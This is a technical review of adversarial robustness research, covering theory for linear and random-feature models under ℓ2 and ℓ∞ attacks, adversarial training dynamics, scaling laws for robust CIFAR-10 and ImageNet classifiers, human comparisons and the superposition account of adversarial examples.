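In a linear model, adding parameters also adds input dimensions. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) varies the two separately by using p random ReLU features of a d-dimensional Gaussian input x. The true output is β·x plus noise of variance σ², where β has length 1. Training adjusts the output weights to minimise the squared error under ℓ₂ attacks.

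With high-dimensional inputs, few neurons switch on or off during an attack of fixed radius. The largest error is therefore approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}|y-f(x+\delta)|\;\approx\;|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2 .$$

The gradient has nearly the same length for almost all inputs, so the limiting adversarial risk again depends on only a few numbers. The exact formula comes from an optimisation over five variables, and simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 matched it closely.

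Without an attack, the largest models had the lowest test error, but under attack they often did not. With three samples per dimension, no label noise and ε up to 0.5, the adversarial risk was lowest at a finite p/n above 1 and rose beyond it. With ε = 1 or more, the risk first rose and later fell as features were added, but it always stayed above 1 + σ², the risk of a function that outputs zero everywhere. The trained model can't do worse than the zero function on the attacked training inputs, because that function is available during training, so its higher risk on new inputs must come from overfitting.

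This comparison is less damning than it sounds, because the standard definition penalizes the true function β·x too. Even without noise, that function has an adversarial risk of ε², so at ε = 1 it does no better than always predicting zero. Under consistent attacks, which preserve the true output, its risk would be zero at every radius. Hassani and Javanmard's result shows that larger models can be worse under unrestricted attacks, but it doesn't determine how they would compare under consistent ones.

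### The attacker's norm

The approximation above is exact for linear regression, with the dual norm of the fitted weights β̂ replacing the gradient's length. Ribeiro and Schön (2022) used this in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* to show that adding features can have opposite effects on robustness under different norms.

Each parameter here corresponds to one input feature, so p = d. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, the true weights have length r, and the label noise has variance σ². For p > n, the minimum-norm fit satisfies

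$$\|\hat\beta\|_2^2\;\to\;\frac{r^2}{p/n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{p/n-1}.$$

Its ℓ₂ norm goes to zero as features are added, so an ℓ₂ attack of fixed radius has less and less effect. The weights are also spread over more features, which makes their ℓ₁ norm about 0.8√p times their ℓ₂ norm. Ribeiro and Schön found this factor in experiments and stated the corresponding result for random projections as a conjecture. With n = 100 and r = σ = 1, these formulas give:

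| p/n | Risk without attack | Effect of ℓ₂ attack, ε = 2 | Effect of ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.01 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.28 | 1.1 |

The last two columns show the largest change in the output. The improvement under ℓ₂ attacks is of little use here, because the model becomes robust by making predictions close to zero, and a function that outputs zero everywhere also has a risk of 2.

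Ribeiro and Schön therefore also studied features that are noisy views of 20 latent variables, so that adding features improves accuracy. As the number of features p grew, the risk under ℓ₂ attacks fell, but the risk under ℓ∞ attacks rose.

A simpler example explains the rise. Let the output y have variance 1, and let each of p features be y/√p plus independent noise of the same typical size. A linear model that gives every feature a weight of 1/√p predicts y with a risk of 1/p. The ℓ₁ norm of its weights is √p. With p = 10,000, an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.001 can therefore change the model's output by 0.1. This raises the risk from 0.0001 to at least 0.01, although the attack changes each feature by only about 7% of its typical size.

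However, the growth with p depends on how the features are scaled. In this example, each feature shrinks as 1/√p while ε stays fixed, so the attack becomes larger relative to the features. If each feature is instead y plus noise of variance 1, the weights are 1/p. Their ℓ₁ norm is then 1 for every p, so the effect of an ℓ∞ attack stays constant. This second scaling suits images better, since raising the resolution doesn't make pixel values smaller.

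### Harm from interpolation without noise

Peng and Yang proved that interpolation does harm in a fixed dimension, where the harm comes from fitting noisy labels. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) proves that in the proportional limit interpolation can do harm without any noise, for linear regression under consistent ℓ₂ attacks.

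If d exceeds n, the samples don't determine the true weights θ\*. Let A be the error of the fitted weights along θ\*, and B the length of their component at right angles to it. With θ\* of length 1, the risk without an attack is A² + B², and the adversarial risk is

$$A^2+(1+\varepsilon^2)B^2+\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}\,B^2\,(A^2+B^2)} .$$

A consistent attacker can exploit only B. A ridge penalty reduces B but increases A, because it shrinks all the weights. For d = 4n and ε = 0.4, the theorem gives:

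| Fit | A² | B² | Risk without attack | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, minimum norm | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge penalty of 3 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Zero function | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Of the three, the exact fit is the most accurate without an attack and the least accurate under attack. Ridge regression is slightly better than predicting zero. The problem disappears if n is at least d, because noiseless samples then determine θ\* exactly. The harm therefore comes from having too few samples for the dimension.

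Regularization can also help when training is already adversarial. Donhauser and colleagues trained logistic regression on ℓ∞ attacks with d = 8n and found that a ridge penalty or early stopping lowered both the ordinary and the adversarial error. Early stopping also made small neural networks more robust on MNIST ones and threes, after the researchers had removed images with doubtful labels.

### Useful features and robust features

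So far, the inputs have mostly varied equally in all directions. Tanner and colleagues let the variance differ between blocks of features. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so under attack.

Two features are enough to show the conflict. Let x₁ have standard deviation 1 and x₂ standard deviation 0.1, and let the true label be the sign of x₁ + 5x₂. Both features help predict the label, but a classifier needs a large weight on x₂ to use it, and that weight also helps an attacker. At an ℓ₂ radius of 0.1, the true rule has a standard robust error of 35%. A classifier that ignores x₂ misclassifies 15% of unattacked inputs, but its standard robust error is 19%.

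If all the features are of one type, this choice doesn't exist. Tanner and colleagues proved that the effect of adversarial training on both errors then shrinks at least as fast as d/n, so it disappears when data are plentiful. With two types, adversarial training still has an effect when n/d is very large. Protecting the less robust features more strongly lowered the boundary error but raised the error without an attack, and for small enough ε the total adversarial error fell. Protecting all features equally also worked well, because a perturbation of a given size has more effect on features with low variance.

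Some protection against attacks doesn't reduce accuracy. If an attack acts on directions that don't affect the true label, a large enough training radius can eliminate the boundary error. Directions normal to a flat data manifold are an extreme case, because they carry no information about the label. Robustness and accuracy trade off only when the attacked directions help to predict the label.

### The course of adversarial training

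These results describe models at the end of training. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) calculates the whole course of training for linear and similar models trained on each sample once. As d grows, random differences between training runs vanish, and the adversarial risk follows a curve that solves a system of differential equations.

For linear regression, adversarial training behaves like ordinary training with a ridge penalty that changes over time. Let s be the typical size of the error and w the current weights. Differentiating the expected adversarial loss for Gaussian data gives an effective penalty of

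$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\varepsilon^2+b\,\varepsilon\,s/\|w\|}{1+b\,\varepsilon\,\|w\|/s},\qquad b=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.8,$$

when the learning rate is small. For ε = 0.5, it is about 4.1 early in training, when s = 1 and ‖w‖ = 0.1, and falls to 0.12 when s = 0.2 and ‖w‖ = 0.9. Sabelli proved that if the process converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem whose penalty is the limit of the effective one.

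Sabelli also proved that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best weights, even without label noise. In ordinary noiseless regression, the error on every sample goes to zero, and so does the size of the training steps. Under attack, each sample still has an error of at least ε‖w‖, so the steps stay large enough to overshoot.

### From random features to learned features

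In this limit, random features behave much like linear regression. Hassani and Javanmard proved that one can calculate the adversarial risk by replacing each ReLU neuron's response to a Gaussian input with half the neuron's linear input plus independent noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Adding neurons averages out this noise but doesn't help the model learn a nonlinear function of the input, because the replacement contains no nonlinear signal. A network that learns features can change its first-layer weights to find such a function, so the curves for random features may not apply to it.

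Vilucchio and colleagues say that their theory doesn't cover feature learning. Their ReLU network could learn features, but a linear rule generated the true labels, so learning them would have helped little. The network's agreement with the linear theory is therefore weak evidence about networks trained on photographs.

The geometry of the data also differs. Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction fill the whole input space, so there is no data manifold for an attack to leave. The blocks of low-variance features that Tanner and colleagues studied are closer to real images, but their classifier is linear, so it responds to a given perturbation the same way at every input. On a curved manifold, the part of a network's gradient normal to the manifold can vary from point to point, and none of these exact formulas describes that variation.

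## Do networks become more robust in practice as they and their data grow?

The exact formulas cover only linear and nearly linear models, so for real image classifiers we rely on measurements. After ordinary training, wider networks withstand somewhat larger perturbations, but even very large ones fail almost completely at the standard radii. After adversarial training, robust accuracy rises slowly with network and data set size, and the main published extrapolation for CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%.

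### Wider networks with ordinary training

*Dithering Defense* (2026) describes attacks on three vision transformers that retrieve matching photographs. All three come from one family, and the largest has 300 million parameters. Without a defence, every attack reduced each model's average precision to below 1.6%. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that the widely used DINOv2 image models are also extremely vulnerable, even to attacks that only disrupt the model's internal representation and ignore the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all models without adversarial training fall below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of three gradient attacks and one random search.

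Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, looked for smaller differences by measuring accuracy over a range of radii. They trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on MNIST and a residual network on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths, varying only the width of each architecture. The wider networks made fewer errors under both PGD and AutoAttack, even where extra width had stopped improving accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

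*Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (2022) had reported a similar trend on small data sets, but without checking whether the attacks worked properly. Gupta and colleagues ran a tool that checks for six known signs of a failing attack and found none, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the trend. They also estimated Lipschitz constants from the steepest slopes they could find near test images. For the fully connected and residual networks, lower estimates correlated with higher robust accuracy.

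This experiment resembles the limit in which p grows while n stays fixed (48,000 digits or 40,000 photographs). The law of robustness permits a smoother fit in that limit, and training seems to have produced one in these cases. The trend also fits the mean-field regime, where the leftover normal gradient shrinks as 1/√m, better than the kernel regime, where it stays constant. But Gupta and colleagues used weight decay and kept the version of each network with the best validation accuracy. Both choices can limit how much noise a network fits, so we can't tell from the trend which theory is right.

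*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) tested networks that stayed in the kernel regime, stopping training as soon as any neuron's weights had moved too far for that regime. The smallest successful perturbation, relative to the norm of the input, shrank as 1/√d, as it does for random networks.

### More training images

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that pre-training on more unattacked images didn't improve robustness under PGD or AutoAttack. Later comparisons cover far larger data sets but often use weaker tests. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for example, includes random changes of colour and brightness among its tests. Under these changes, a transformer trained on 2 billion images had an average failure rate of 9.4%, compared with 10.7% for one with the same architecture trained only on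 ImageNet. The training methods also differed, and results under random changes are weak evidence of how a model performs in the worst case.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved that robust learning can require vastly more data than accurate learning. In their construction, the first d − 1 coordinates of an input are each +1 or −1 at random. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign gives the label. The label is also a fixed but arbitrary function of the other coordinates. A classifier can be accurate using only the last coordinate, but an attacker can set that coordinate to zero. A robust classifier therefore has to learn the arbitrary function, which requires training data that covers nearly every combination of the other coordinates.

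For a million samples, the construction uses d = 27, which gives about 67 million combinations. The samples cover at most 1.5% of them. On the rest, a robust classifier can do no better than chance, so its robust accuracy is below 51% on average. The order of limits matters here too, because d has to grow with the logarithm of n. If d stays fixed, the samples eventually cover every combination as n grows.

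Real images seem to contain something like the tiny coordinate. Prach and Lampert projected images onto directions that hold a tiny share of the variance, and networks could still classify the projections accurately. Tanner and colleagues would call these directions useful but not robust, because a small perturbation overwrites them.

Prach and Lampert also trained networks whose architecture keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1 or below, so their robustness can be certified without running an attack. These networks could fit the training images robustly but generalised poorly. More training data reliably improved their certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) had already proved that robust classification can take more samples than ordinary classification, even for a mixture of two Gaussians.

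### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted the first detailed scaling law for adversarial training. They trained residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, attacking each image with ten steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. With perfect synthetic images, the law is

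$$L(p,n)=\frac{A}{p^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{n^{\beta}}+E .$$

L is a test loss that combines errors on attacked and unattacked images. The first term is the loss added by having a finite network, the second is the loss added by having finite data, and E is the loss that remains when both are infinite. Worse synthetic images raise B and E. The fit multiplies E by (1 + FID)^γ, where γ is a fitted constant and FID measures how much the synthetic images differ statistically from real ones. For one of the better image generators, with an FID of 1.76, this raises the remaining loss from 0.48 to 0.56.

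The law also implies that, to make the best use of a computing budget C, the number of parameters should grow as C^0.48 and the number of images as C^0.52. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with a network of 79 million parameters. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point more than the previous best network of that type, which had 267 million parameters and used the same training budget. Their largest network, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71%.

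The experiments took more than 10²² arithmetic operations in total, including more than 10²¹ for the largest network. According to the law, robust accuracy approaches a ceiling of about 90%, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly a billion times as many as the largest network used, so the numbers of parameters and images would each have to increase about 30,000-fold.

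The ceiling is much less certain than the trend within the measured range. The formula assumes that E is constant, and a fit to runs of up to about 10²¹ operations can't show that the loss stops falling at 10³⁰. E also includes more than unavoidable mistakes. The training target for the correct class was a probability of about 0.91 instead of 1, which alone gives even a perfect classifier a loss of at least 0.09.

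*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also reports diminishing returns from larger models. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) gives one possible reason. If the penalty that keeps the output stable under attack has a fixed strength, wider networks become more accurate but less stable, so they need a stronger penalty. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same strength throughout, so their law may underestimate what large networks can do.

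Since p and n grow at nearly the same rate, the law resembles the proportional limit, except that d stays at 3,072. The networks also saw almost every synthetic image only once, so they had little chance to memorise noisy labels. The logarithmic growth in risk that Hou and colleagues proved for exact fits therefore needn't appear. A plateau does occur in one of the linear theories. Sabelli proved that if the variances of the inputs follow a power law, the adversarial risk stays between two constants throughout training as d goes to infinity. But that result concerns the length of training, not growth in p and n.

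### People and the 90% ceiling

Some of the remaining errors may come from attacks that change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. On average, they chose the original label for about 64% of them. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

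The agreement is suggestive, but the human study had only three participants, all from the research team. The attack also targeted the network rather than the participants. An attack designed to fool people could have lowered their score, so the 90% figure doesn't measure human robust accuracy in the sense used for networks.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of that class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%. The invalid images therefore explain part of the network's shortfall, but it still trails people by about 17 percentage points.

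Removing invalid images brings the benchmark closer to measuring the consistent robust error used by Vilucchio and colleagues. Nobody has an exact labelling rule for photographs, so we can't tell whether that error would approach zero with more data, as it does in their linear model.

### The best robust accuracy in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined the 186 models in RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack. The best CIFAR-10 model, an adversarially trained network modified after training with a method called MeanSparse, reaches 75.28% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports a higher figure, 78.21%, for the same type of network under a different attack, 50 steps of PGD. Progress has slowed. None of the CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's survey dates from after 2024, and the best result is only about 1.6 points above that of Bartoldson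 and colleagues.

On ImageNet, with the smaller radius of 4/255, the listed models' robust accuracy ranges from 26% to 64%. The ranking omits at least one much larger network, trained on web-scale data, that has scored higher. Robustness also lowers accuracy on unattacked images. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 78% on these, compared with 91% for the best ordinary model.

Some defences use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean an image before classifying it. Their AutoAttack scores are hard to compare with the scores above. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of such defences because of gradient masking.

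Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, tested on the same 1,000 images at a radius of 4/255:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy without attack (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
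| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

The larger networks are more robust, but the architectures and training recipes also differ, so size isn't necessarily the cause.

Reznik and colleagues then used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of these networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time on the pictures made so that it disagreed with another network, but the average over the four had to be 50% because each person's choice matches exactly one network in the pair. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A robust network's boundary between classes can therefore still differ from people's, even though small perturbations rarely change its answers.

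### Language models

For language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes mixed results, with greater size helping against some attacks and making other problems worse. The outcome also depends on how much computing power the attacker and the defender use, so comparing model sizes at a fixed attack budget can mislead. The geometry is different too, because text consists of discrete tokens, and an attacker has to replace or add whole tokens instead of shifting every input number slightly. A model turns tokens into vectors, but someone who can only type text can reach only a discrete set of them. Such an attacker therefore has no smooth path of valid inputs, and no tangential or normal gradient to follow directly.

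### Features that share dimensions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a cause of adversarial examples that doesn't require a data manifold. A layer with m neurons has only m perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than m features if few of them are active at once. This is called superposition. Because the features share dimensions, activating one slightly changes the values the network computes for others.

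Suppose a layer represents F features by random directions of length 1. Two such directions typically overlap by about 1/√m. An attacker who changes all the other features slightly, with the right signs and a total ℓ₂ length of ε, changes the reading of a chosen feature by about

$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{F-1}{m}} .$$

With 100 features and 20 neurons, an adversarial change of length ε can have an effect of 2.2ε, while a random change of the same length has an effect of about 0.22ε. An attack can therefore cause large interference even when interference is harmless on average.

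The predicted effect of width depends on whether the number of features, F, grows with it. If F stays fixed, widening the layer reduces interference between features, and once the width m reaches F, the features can all be perpendicular. If a wider network learns proportionally more features, F/m stays constant and so does the vulnerability.

Gorton and Lewis kept the width fixed, training small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. They made the features rarer in the data, which led the networks to store more of them. Networks with more superposition, meaning more features per dimension, were generally easier to attack, except when pairs of features occupied opposite ends of the same direction. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In these small networks, superposition and robustness therefore affected each other, although changing how rare the features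 are also changes the data that the attacker starts from.

The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. They fitted sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features in a large dictionary. The activity of the more robust networks was easier to reconstruct, which they interpret as less superposition. But robust networks might use fewer directions, which would also make reconstruction easier. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected from interference, though unfamiliar inputs might activate more features for other reasons.

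In this account, the attacker exploits features that the network needs, whereas in the off-manifold account the attacker exploits random weights left over from initialisation. The small networks' data vary in all 100 input directions, so the codimension is zero and no first-layer weights stay frozen. The accounts still overlap, because an input that slightly activates nearly all the features is very unlike the sparse data.

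The two accounts also imply different remedies. Smaller initial weights should reduce a leftover normal gradient but not the interference between learned features. More neurons should reduce interference if the number of features stays fixed, but in the kernel regime they don't shrink the leftover gradient. The width trend that Gupta and colleagues measured is consistent with superposition, the mean-field regime and the law of robustness, so it can't distinguish between them. An experiment could do so by varying width and initial scale separately while tracking the number of features.
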